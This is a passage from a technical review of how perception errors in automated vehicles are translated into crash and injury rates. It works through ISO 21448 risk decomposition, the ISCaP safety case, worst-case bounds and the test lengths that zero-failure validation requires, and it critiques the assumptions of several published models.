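The count of critical misses is even less reliable. Kaul and colleagues score an object only if it could collide with the vehicle within five seconds, and their standard check ignores lanes and road edges. About 90 percent of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses in nuScenes from 2,946 to 47. This check can leave out collisions that a sudden manoeuvre would cause, so the right number probably lies between the two. Kaul and colleagues recommend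 using the scores to find errors worth examining, but advise against using them to certify a vehicle.

### The ISO 21448 formula

A criticality score describes one error in one scene. For a rate of harm, an annex to ISO 21448 breaks the acceptance criterion into four factors:

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

- A is the acceptable rate of a given harm.
- R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB), such as braking for an object that isn't there.
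- P(E|HB) is exposure: the probability that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, for example with a car close behind.
- P(C|E) is controllability, or rather the lack of it: the probability that nobody manages to avert the collision.
- P(S|C) is severity: the probability that the outcome is at least as bad as the harm in question.

The analyst solves the formula for R, which testers can observe. Suppose needless braking is allowed to cause at most one serious injury per 10 million hours. A car is close behind in 20 percent of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10 percent of those, and 5 percent of the collisions cause a serious injury. One needless braking in 1,000 then causes a serious injury, so the vehicle may brake needlessly at most once per 10,000 hours. Testers can check that rate with a thousandth of the driving they would need to check the injury rate directly.

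The reduction is only as reliable as the three probabilities. If the real shares were 40, 20 and 10 percent, each double the assumed value, the vehicle would still pass while causing eight times the acceptable harm. Betschinske and colleagues add that the formula does not carry the statistical uncertainty of the factors through to the result.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) raises more basic objections, one of which is that P(S|C) conditions severity only on the failure to avert the collision. Severity also depends on the situation and on what the vehicle did. For example, a driver who fails to avoid a braking car is likely to fare worse on a motorway than in a traffic jam. Putze and colleagues would therefore write P(S|C,E,HB).

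The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but more than one such behaviour can cause the same injury. Putze and colleagues give the example of a truck with plates of ice on its roof. An automated vehicle behind it may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, or it may react to falling ice with a badly designed evasive manoeuvre. In both cases the ice can hit the vehicle and injure the people inside. If the manufacturer allowed each behaviour the full acceptable rate of harm, the total could be twice that rate.

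The annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data, but they also depend on the automated vehicle itself. A system that works only in traffic jams, or only behind another vehicle, is behind a truck more often than an average human driver, and so is one whose route planner prefers motorways. Controllability also changes. ISO 26262 defines it as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm, and in a driverless car those people no longer include a driver. Putze and colleagues propose also counting the system's own reactions.

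They replace the product with a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T)

This gives an upper limit, because combinations that occur together count more than once. The inequality is sound, but it needs far more data. With ten triggering conditions, five behaviours and five events, there can be 250 products to estimate. Any of them may change when the manufacturer changes the software, and Putze and colleagues leave open how to measure them. The limit also holds only if all harm arises from combinations on the list, so it does not cover hazards that nobody has identified.

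Putze and colleagues point out that the binding clauses of ISO 21448 let a manufacturer assess every risk qualitatively, so the standard does not require any of this arithmetic.

### The Intel and Mobileye model

Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use a simpler calculation:

crash rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

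The second factor combines exposure and controllability, because a dangerous situation here means one in which a perception error will cause a collision. Separate terms can be used for false alarms and misses, and for different roads and speeds.

The motorway analysis leaves out false alarms. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the vehicle brake hard for a full second can cause a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. Such short gaps were rare in highD, a dataset of about 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. The analysis counts a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if a collision with a slower vehicle ahead is less than five seconds away.

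| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

A vehicle on these motorways is therefore in a dangerous situation 19.9 percent of the time. The paper once gives the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed band, but its later results use 0.199.

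If misses are equally common at all speeds, dividing the target crash rate by 0.199 gives the permitted rate of severe misses. A target of one crash in a million hours permits one severe miss in 200,000 hours, and a target of one in ten million permits one in two million. Matching the human benchmark of one crash in 130,000 hours requires no more than one severe miss in about 26,000 hours. Only four in five severe misses pass without a crash, so perception has to be nearly as reliable as the whole vehicle.

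Oboril and colleagues then apply the model to PointPillars, a lidar detector with a recall of about 90 percent. Because the Lyft recordings lack detailed speeds, the researchers assume the worst case, in which every missed vehicle is stationary and the automated vehicle is driving at the speed limit. Multiplying the detector's 12.1 severely missed frames per hour by 0.199 gives 2.4 crashes per hour, or one every 0.41 hours.

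But a vehicle cannot crash separately in each frame of the same miss. Counting events gives

3 misses / 1.4 hours × 0.199 = 0.43 crashes per hour, or one every 2.3 hours.

A nearly sixfold difference could decide whether a detector close to the target passes. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their rate has this problem because it treats every frame as a new situation.

Counting events does not fully solve the problem, because a longer miss is more likely to overlap a dangerous situation. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, took the timing of dangerous situations from the same highD recordings. At 100 to 130 km/h, these situations lasted about 4 seconds on average, with about 18 seconds between them. If they arrive at random, a one-second miss overlaps a dangerous situation about 23 percent of the time,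 and a 20-second miss about 73 percent. A single factor of 0.199 is therefore reasonable for brief misses but much too low for persistent ones that a tracker cannot correct.

Other simplifications also affect the estimated crash rate. The model counts every miss in a "dangerous" situation as a crash, which overstates the rate because five seconds is ample time to brake and many of these misses would end harmlessly. It also counts distance twice, which understates the rate. A miss is severe only if the missed vehicle is closer than the safe distance, and the factor of 0.199 then reduces the rate again, partly because vehicles are often far apart. The size of these effects is unknown, so a crash every 2.3 hours is best read as an illustration of the method.

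### Fog, night and crowding

Multiplying the two factors is correct only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. Oboril and colleagues assume independence without testing it, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In later papers, the Intel researchers and their academic partners say that a hazardous environment may also be especially hard for perception.

The possible error is limited, however, because there cannot be more crashes than severe misses, even if every severe miss occurs in a dangerous situation. With a factor of 0.199, dependence can therefore raise the crash rate at most about fivefold.

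Fog could reduce that margin. Suppose 1 percent of driving takes place in fog, where misses are 100 times as common as in clear weather and dangerous situations three times as common. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average rate of dangerous situations then gives about half the true crash rate. These values are illustrative but fairly extreme, and the error is still only a factor of two.

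Crowding probably has a smaller effect. In dense traffic, vehicles block one another from view and drive closer together. In the highD data, the slowest speed band has the largest share of dangerous situations. If misses were three times as common in that band as in the other two, the crash rate would be 17 percent higher than the model predicts.

Cameras record less detail at night, but roads are also emptier, so a vehicle spends less time close behind another. The assumption of independence might therefore overstate the risk from vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could understate the risk from an unlit, broken-down car, because darkness makes the car harder for the detector to find and harder for a driver behind to avoid.

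Rain can shorten a sensor's range and lengthen a car's stopping distance, and the two effects together can cause a crash that neither would cause alone. Lee, Dela Cruz and Sturm, in *Quantifying integrated safety risk in highly automated vehicles*, cite a calculation that very heavy rain, at 50 millimetres an hour, shortens a radar's range for detecting a vehicle from 100 to 83.1 metres. A car at 100 km/h that reacts to a stationary vehicle in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road stops in about 62 metres, so the shorter range would be enough. If the wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 91 metres. It would still stop in time with the full range, but with the shorter range it hits the vehicle at 32 km/h. An analyst who combined the radar's range in rain with braking on a dry road would find no crash.

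The limit of five applies because dangerous situations, as Oboril and colleagues define them, are common. The limit is much higher for rare situations. If a vehicle spends one hour in 100,000 near a pedestrian on a motorway, dependence could in principle make the crash rate 100,000 times higher than the product. An overturned truck is a plausible case of strong dependence, because its unusual appearance makes a miss more likely and its position across the lane makes the miss dangerous. The limit also assumes that the average error rate is correct. If testers record only in clear weather, they will underestimate that rate, and correcting for dependence will not fix the error.

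### How often a missed hazard becomes a crash

Popov and colleagues, from City, University of London and Intel, model a vehicle as moving through a sequence of states. Hazards arise at random, and the perception system either detects or misses each one. A missed hazard may disappear, lead to an accident, or be detected late, and a late detection can still end in an accident. The researchers calculate the probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of nonstop driving.

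On a motorway, that probability was almost 2 percent if the perception system missed 1 hazard in 10,000, 8 percent if it missed 5 in 10,000, and more than 30 percent if it missed 10 in 10,000. If accidents rise in proportion to missed hazards, the first two figures imply only about 15 to 18 percent for the third, so the third run may have used a different setting.

The first result is easy to reconstruct. If a 4-second hazard follows every 18-second gap, the vehicle meets about 160 hazards an hour, or 1.5 million in 9,100 hours. It overlooks about 150 of them. In the model, a late-detected hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an accident (2 in 10,000 in some runs), so the probability of an accident over those hours is 1.5 to 3 percent.

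The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Popov and colleagues had no data for this step, so they chose a range of values. In a paper from the same year, written with two of the same researchers, Oboril and colleagues assume that a severe miss in a dangerous situation always leads to a crash. Part of the difference is justified, because an overlooked hazard in the state model may be brief and mild, while a severe miss is by definition serious. But the two models differ by a factor of 10,000 at the step from miss to crash, far more than any plausible dependence on fog or traffic could explain.

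In the state model, Popov and colleagues also varied the average time for which a hazard goes unnoticed from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, then tried values ten times longer, and saw no visible change in safety. They conclude that developers need not estimate this time precisely. But duration could hardly have mattered in their model, because it gives an overlooked hazard a fixed probability of leading to an accident, regardless of how long the vehicle overlooks it. Duration would clearly matter on the road, where a car closing on a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h travels 22 metres in 0.8 seconds and 89 metres in 3.2 seconds.

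Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors, which can have a large effect even when they are rare. With 160 hazards an hour, a planner that mishandles only one correctly detected hazard in a million causes an accident every 6,250 hours, about 20 times as often as the human benchmark. In the state model, that failure rate raised the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours to about 80 percent. The hazards in this model are frequent and mostly mild, so the actual failure rate may be lower than one in a million. Even so, a formal planning model such as RSS has to work almost perfectly before perception becomes the main source of crashes.

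*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to roads with intersections. Its model has eight states, which combine the vehicle's location (at an intersection or between two), its speed (above or below 15 m/s, or 54 km/h) and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often vehicles move between these states. Only accidents in the fast states count as serious.

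To isolate perception, they assumed that the planner handles every promptly detected hazard correctly. They also assumed that perception eventually notices every hazard and that no accident happens before it does. The probabilities of an accident in 9,100 hours were:

| Hazards overlooked at first | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |

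A tenfold improvement in perception thus makes accidents about ten times rarer. Even the weaker system would have a serious accident only once in about 9 million hours, near the strict end of the target set by Oboril and colleagues. But with the same rate of overlooked hazards, 1 in 10,000, the motorway model gave an accident probability of almost 2 percent, roughly 100 times the combined probability here. The two models differ in their roads, speeds and assumptions about what happens after a late detection, and Popov and colleagues again had no measurements to support those assumptions. They also describe both rates of overlooked hazards as "likely very optimistic" for real perception systems.

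The comparisons within the intersection model are more useful than its absolute numbers. The same rate of overlooked hazards causes more accidents between intersections at high speed, and more at intersections at low speed. Popov and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first improve detection for fast driving between intersections. This ranking depends mainly on how often each kind of hazard occurs, which they measured, but it also assumes that a late detection is about equally dangerous everywhere.

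### Injecting errors in simulation

Researchers can use simulation to estimate the missing step. In fault injection, they deliberately corrupt part of a system and observe the consequences. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) applies fault injection to the list of objects that perception passes to the planner, so its method does not depend on the type of sensor or detector. The simulated vehicle crosses an intersection without traffic lights while other cars drive across its path. It predicts gaps in the traffic and adjusts its speed to arrive in the middle of one.

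They analysed 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Injected errors of all kinds together multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 and reduced the average closest distance to another car from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The effect varied with the kind of error:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | 5.2 |
| A blind region in the field of view | 4.9 |
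| Objects drifting in angle | 2.5 |
| Phantom objects | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |

Objects that drifted in a straight line brought the vehicle closer to other cars but did not significantly increase collisions. Measuring only the closest distance would have overstated the danger of that error in this test.

The order in the table is plausible and supports the emphasis on misses in the crash calculations. But phantoms still doubled the odds of a collision, so the reasons for ignoring them on motorways do not apply at intersections. Nascimento and colleagues simulated only collisions with crossing traffic and so left out rear-end crashes, the main danger of needless braking.

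The ratios are unlikely to hold for a real vehicle. Even without injected errors, about 1 crossing in 100 ended in a collision, which would be intolerable on the road. Missed objects added roughly four collisions per 100 crossings, raising the risk about fivefold. If they added as many for a vehicle that otherwise crashed once in a million crossings, the risk would rise 40,000-fold. The useful quantity for a safety case is the probability of a collision given a particular miss. Engineers would have to measure it with the vehicle's own planner, because the same miss may cause a collision with one planner but not with a more cautious one.

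### From collision to injury

The last step has the best data, at least for people in cars. Lee and colleagues use a curve that earlier researchers fitted to crash records from the event recorders in cars. It gives the probability that a frontal collision seriously or fatally injures an occupant:

P(serious injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(8.1231 − 0.0548 × v))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. The probability is 0.15 percent at 30 km/h, 0.5 percent at 50, 6.6 percent at 100 and 27 percent at 130. Late detection is therefore much better than none. In the earlier example, the car that detects a stationary vehicle at 60 metres hits it at 91 km/h instead of 130, which cuts the risk of serious injury from 27 to about 4 percent.

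Lee and colleagues combine this curve with the probabilities of a miss and a collision. In one example, a car drives at 100 km/h with a radar range of 100 metres, and the probability of a miss rises with distance. The risk of serious injury from an undetected vehicle is 2.4 in a million for each one-second check. If that risk were constant, a serious injury would occur about every 116 hours. The risk is so high because the calculation assumes that a vehicle is always somewhere within radar range and that the car will hit it if it is close enough and undetected. These assumptions are a cautious basis for choosing a safe speed at a given moment, but calculating a crash rate also requires a realistic estimate of how often a vehicle is there.

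The curve also casts doubt on the 30 km/h threshold that Oboril and colleagues use for severe crashes. At that impact speed, only about one frontal collision in 650 seriously injures a given occupant of the striking car. Many of the crashes they class as severe would cause minor injuries or none. By coincidence, this makes the model more comparable to its human benchmark of 130,000 hours, which probably covers accidents with injuries of any degree. Both figures then roughly describe injury accidents, so a manufacturer could not use the comparison to support a claim about deaths.

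The curve does not apply to pedestrians and cyclists, who have no car body, belt or airbag to protect them. A missed detection at 50 km/h that would probably leave a driver unhurt can kill a pedestrian, so assessing a vehicle that drives in a city requires separate injury curves for these groups.

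## A worked safety argument from detector tests to a crash bound

In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada and DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier, joined these steps into a single safety argument. They wanted to close a gap in earlier safety cases. One template they reviewed offered two sample claims: that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images. The template did not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

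Salay and colleagues call their template the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It is a tree of claims, each of which puts an upper bound on a probability. Every step between claims follows from probability theory, and engineers generalize from test data only at the bottom of the tree. If the bottom claims and the stated assumptions are true, the top claim must be true.

### How ISCaP divides the risk

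The top claim concerns one frame picked at random from all the vehicle's driving. It puts a bound on the probability that the vehicle crashes in that frame because of a perception error. The rest of the vehicle is assumed to work as designed. ISCaP then breaks the bound down in four steps:

1. Engineers list the hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, the vehicle is waiting to turn left and the detector misses an oncoming car for so long that the vehicle pulls out in front of it. The top bound must cover the sum of the bounds for all listed patterns, plus a residual for crashes that fit none of them.
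2. For each pattern, they multiply three probabilities: the exposure (how often the scenario occurs), the misperception rate (how often the errors occur in that scenario) and the crash rate (how often those errors then end in a crash). They must also show that the pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in the scenario.
3. They divide the misperception rate by perception conditions, such as darkness or the colour of the other car. These change how well the detector works but not how the vehicle drives. Anything left over counts as the normal condition.
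4. For each condition, they calculate the probability of the whole sequence of errors from the detector's error rate in single frames. Salay and colleagues call this formula the linking expression.

In short:

crash probability per frame ≤ residual + Σ (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate)

Engineers can use the tree to divide a tolerable crash rate among the patterns or, in the other direction, to calculate a bound on the crash rate from test results. When they retrain the detector, they only have to repeat the frame-level tests, because the other claims do not depend on which detector the vehicle uses.

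The frame-level tests also count fewer objects than ordinary recall does. When a vehicle approaches a stopped car, only a failure to detect the car directly ahead counts as a miss.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern, in which the detector misses a stopped car that the vehicle is approaching. They use PointPillars, the lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested, and frames from KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and processes 10 frames a second. It starts to brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², about 35 metres from the stopped car in order to stop 4 metres short. Braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

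If the tracker loses the stopped car during those 55 frames, the vehicle stops braking and may speed up again. Using simple physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that a 0.48-second interruption can make a collision unavoidable. They write that the worst such interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, but their braking figures suggest that 19.65 metres is the distance the vehicle has covered since it began to brake, which leaves about 15 metres to go.

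At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds means five frames without braking. The tracker drops a car only after nine misses in a row, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

The calculation counts any 14 misses among the 55 frames, even scattered ones. This is cautious, because the tracker bridges short gaps and even two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless. Salay and colleagues are also cautious in setting the crash rate to 1, which treats every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash. But they assume that misses are independent, and this assumption is not cautious. It gives the linking expression

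P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where p is the miss rate per frame and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

The only special perception condition is crowding, defined as more than 10 objects within 40 metres. Salay and colleagues do not give the probabilities at the measured miss rates, but the table includes them, calculated with the same formula.

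| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses, at the measured rate | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance of 14 or more misses, at the upper bound | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

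The contributions add up to a misperception rate of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach. The result is

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

Salay and colleagues stop at this figure, which is small because it covers a single frame. An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the bound is 0.0079 crashes an hour, or one crash in 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The vehicle approaches about 80 stopped cars an hour, so it may hit 1 in 10,000 of them.

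Human drivers on German motorways have one injury accident in about 130,000 hours, a rate a thousand times lower than the bound, but the comparison is not quite fair. The bound is an upper limit, and the true crash rate could be far lower, especially since few roads have a stopped car at every intersection. The human figure also counts only injury accidents, whereas the example counts any contact as a crash. By the same physics, five frames without braking at the worst moment end in a bump at about 5 km/h. ISCaP is designed for crashes of a single, high severity, and Salay and colleagues recommend a parallel argument for each severity level.

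### What 67 frames do to the result

Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes. The detector actually did slightly better there, missing the car ahead in about 3 of 67 frames, and yet crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the final bound. The small sample is entirely responsible. To allow for luck in the test, Salay and colleagues add a margin to each measured miss rate m:

margin = 2.58 × √(m × (1 − m) / number of frames)

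The margin is 1.5 percentage points for the 1,479 normal frames and 6.5 points for the 67 crowded ones. The larger margin has a large effect because the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate, from about 1 in 10 million at the measured 4.5 percent to 2 in 1,000 at the upper bound of 11 percent. Allowing for sampling error alone therefore makes the crowded-scene term about 20,000 times larger. Without any margins, the same formula would give one crash in about 21,000 hours.

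Dividing the data by crowding made the bound worse. If Salay and colleagues had pooled all 1,546 frames, the same formula would have given a bound of one crash in about 1,200 hours, with the same detector and the same misses. Pooling can hide a condition in which the detector really does fail, but each perception condition that engineers add needs its own test set, large enough to keep the margin small.

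The published margin is also too narrow. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy also depends on the number of misses, and three are too few. An exact calculation for 3 misses in 67 frames gives an upper bound of 15.4 percent instead of 11.0 percent. With that upper bound, the probability of fourteen misses in crowded scenes is 3.6 percent, and the crash bound becomes one crash in 8 hours.

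Engineers could also learn from data which conditions matter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies ISCaP's stopped-car argument to a camera-based detector. Its method learns groups of similar conditions from a record of when the detector was right and wrong. Each group has its own error rate and sampling margin, as well as a typical example that a person can understand, such as clear weather on a city street by day with a certain image contrast. While the vehicle is driving, a monitor uses the same groups to recognize conditions in which the detector is unreliable.

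This is a better way to find conditions than guessing that crowds will be difficult, but it still requires large samples because each group needs its own evidence. Engineers should also measure the error rates on fresh data, since a group that the method selected for its low error rate will tend to look better on the data used to select it than on the road.

### Cars the detector never finds

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 stopped cars is one the detector never finds. At about 80 approaches an hour, these cars alone cause one crash every 12.6 hours. Adding this rate to the original bound gives one crash every 11.5 hours.

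The frame-level test would hardly reveal the problem, because one undetectable car in 1,000 raises the measured miss rate only from 5.2 to 5.3 percent, well within the 1.5-point margin.

Salay and colleagues recognize this weakness. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but write that for unusual cars "the independence assumption is not valid", because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars as future work. ISCaP could accommodate this, and they already explain why different conditions may need different expressions. Rain might disturb each frame separately, for example, while a reflective car body would cause the same error in frame after frame. But engineers would also need to know what share of stopped cars are unusual in this way, which they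 cannot learn by counting missed frames. That share could be at most about 1 in 10 million if these cars alone are to cause no more than one crash in 130,000 hours.

Counting scattered misses gives the argument some protection against milder clustering. If each miss has a 50 percent chance of repeating in the next frame, ISCaP's upper bounds on the miss rates imply 14 misses in a row about once in 5,500 approaches, or once in 69 hours. That violates the published bound by less than a factor of two. But if the chance of repeating is 80 percent, such runs occur nearly three times an hour.

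Stronger braking would reduce crashes caused by random misses but not those caused by undetectable cars. The example assumes emergency braking at 2.86 m/s², while the motorway calculations use 8 m/s². At 8 m/s², a crash would require an interruption of about 0.93 seconds, or 19 misses instead of 14. If misses were independent, the bound would improve from one crash in 126 hours to one in about 88,000 hours. The vehicle would still hit an undetectable car every 12.6 hours, at its full speed of 40 km/h.

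Salay and colleagues also leave the residual unspecified because their example covers only one pattern, so the top claim is "residual + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷". For a full safety case, they suggest starting from an NHTSA list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The remaining 0.6 percent could serve as a basis for the residual. They acknowledge that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers. Because the 0.6 percent is a share of crashes, engineers would also need an overall crash rate to convert it into a probability per frame.

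### Worst cases instead of assumptions

Engineers who cannot justify assuming that misses are independent can assume the worst possible pattern of misses instead. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach for a simple automated braking system. Salay and colleagues consider the paper similar in approach to ISCaP, but limited to an idealized example that omits environmental conditions such as weather.

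For the stopped car, the worst pattern is one in which every approach has either no misses or exactly 14, because this produces as many crashes as possible from a given number of misses. If the miss rate is p, an average approach has 55 × p misses, so the share of approaches with 14 or more cannot exceed

55 × p / 14

With ISCaP's upper bounds on the miss rates, the limit is a crash on 27 percent of approaches, or about one every three minutes. This limit holds however the misses cluster, but it is far too high to support a safety claim.

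To keep this scenario to one crash in 130,000 hours, the detector can miss the stopped car in about 4.5 percent of frames if misses are independent. If engineers assume nothing about how misses cluster, they have to show a miss rate of about 1 in 40 million. Nearly all the apparent safety of a 95 percent detector in this calculation comes from the independence assumption.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues also distinguish between sufficient and necessary conditions for a component. The vehicle meets its safety target if the detector meets a sufficient condition and the other components perform as required. It cannot meet the target if the detector fails a necessary condition.

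In the stopped-car case, a miss rate below 1 in 40 million is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A detector could miss 13 of every 55 frames, or 24 percent, and never cause a crash, as long as it missed no more than 13 frames in any single approach. Between these two rates, the miss rate alone does not determine whether the vehicle is safe.

At this exposure, however, the detector must find all but at most 1 in 10 million stopped cars, because the vehicle hits every car that the detector never finds. Proving that a detector meets this condition would take an enormous test, but a much smaller one can show that it fails. If the detector never finds one of the 1,000 stopped cars in a test, it almost certainly fails the condition, and the manufacturer can send it back for improvement before paying for road tests.

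A safety argument must also combine the uncertainty of all its tests, since it can fail if any one of them is misleading. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add the error probabilities of the separate tests, which is valid even if the tests are related, for example because they use the same recordings. The ISCaP example has three estimates, each with 99 percent confidence: the two miss rates and the share of crowded scenes. Their error probabilities add up to at most 3 percent, so the final bound would hold with at least 97 percent confidence if each margin were correct. Salay and colleagues do not make this calculation and say that ISCaP needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

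The more estimates a safety case combines, the more confidence each one needs. With 100 estimates at 99 percent confidence each, the error probabilities could add up to 100 percent, leaving no guarantee for the whole argument. To have 99 percent confidence in the whole argument, engineers would need 99.99 percent in each estimate. The wider margins this requires would lower the stopped-car bound from 126 hours to about 12, even using the normal approximation.

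### From a crash target to detector requirements

In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a tolerable rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one event in about 1.5 million hours, to calculate how good perception must be. They assume that planning and braking contribute almost nothing to the risk.

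For errors in position and speed, Yu and colleagues use a collision model in which the vehicle follows the RSS rules but overestimates the distance to the car ahead. They accept a collision if the speed difference is no more than 50 km/h, and conclude that the position error may be as large as 17 metres. A car braking at 6 m/s² is still travelling at about 51 km/h when it is 17 metres short of stopping. They then derive a limit of about 10 km/h for errors in the other car's speed.

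These limits are too generous. The injury curve that Lee and colleagues use gives an occupant about a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury in an impact at 50 km/h. The method also leaves errors within the limits out of the crash rate, so a vehicle could meet both requirements while regularly hitting other cars at just under 50 km/h.

For misses, Yu and colleagues use what they call a Bayesian model. It is essentially the ISO 21448 product of conditional probabilities, with a separate term for each 25-metre band of distance ahead of the vehicle. Using the highD motorway recordings, they estimate how often a miss lasting one second would lead to a collision in each band. They then choose the permitted miss rates that meet the crash target with the least testing:

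| Distance ahead | Permitted misses per hour | Roughly one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

Stricter requirements for nearby objects make sense if distant misses are temporary, because a vehicle has more time to recover from a miss at 190 metres. But a detector that never finds a stationary car misses it in the farthest band and in every nearer one. The detector could miss cars this way at the full rate allowed at 175 to 200 metres, one in 640 hours, and the vehicle would hit every one of them.

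Yu and colleagues next divide the requirement for the whole perception system between its parts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly among players. Suppose that improving the lidar detector alone prevents 30 misses, improving the camera detector alone prevents 10, and improving both prevents 36, because the two improvements prevent some of the same misses. The lidar detector contributes 30 if engineers improve it first and 26 if they improve it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 28. The camera detector's value is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, so the two values add up to 36.

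Yu and colleagues gradually replaced the errors of a camera detector and a lidar detector with correct data and measured the effect on EagerMOT, a tracker that combines the two detectors' outputs. In a linear model fitted to the results, the accuracy of the lidar boxes had the largest influence on the tracker's misses, about twice that of the lidar detector's own miss rate and 16 times that of the camera detector's. These comparisons can help a team decide what to improve first.

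Yu and colleagues also use the linear model to set targets for the parts, including miss rates of 3.49 percent for the lidar detector and 9.67 percent for the camera detector. These targets are supposed to keep the whole system within the requirement for the 25–50 metre band, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. In their final test, they report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that the system passes. But that number is more than 20 times larger than the one in the requirement, and it is a rate per frame, not per hour. At 10 frames a second, it means about five missed frames an hour, while the requirement allows one miss in 170,000 hours.

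The reported rate does not match the reported counts either. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 65 had one missed frame and 12 had two, for a total of 89 missed frames in 5.8 million. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, or about one every two hours at KITTI's 10 frames a second. All 1,000 runs also reuse the same 5,793 frames, which cover less than ten minutes of driving, and repeating them adds no new cars for the detector to miss.

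## How much testing a rare failure needs

Evidence about rare failures has to come from new driving, and a short formula gives the minimum amount.

### The zero-failure rule

Let A be the tolerated number of harmful events per kilometre. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, a vehicle exactly at this limit drives τ kilometres without one with probability e^(−A × τ). Testers want a vehicle at or beyond the limit to pass by luck with a probability of at most α, the significance level, which is 5 percent for a test with 95 percent confidence. Setting the two probabilities equal gives the shortest possible test:

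τ = −ln(α) / A

ISO 21448 derives its validation target from the same formula, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. At 95 percent confidence, −ln(α) is 3.0, so the test has to cover three times the average distance between tolerated events without any such event occurring. For Germany's 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, that distance is 3.0 / (4.0 × 10⁻⁹), or about 750 million kilometres.

The rule works equally well in hours. The table assumes 95 percent confidence and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night.

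| Tolerated rate | Failure-free driving | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One injury accident in 130,000 hours (the usual motorway benchmark) | 390,000 hours | 5 months |
| One serious injury in 400,000 hours (the crude motorway estimate) | 1.2 million hours | 16 months |
| One severe collision in 1 million hours | 3.0 million hours | 3.4 years |
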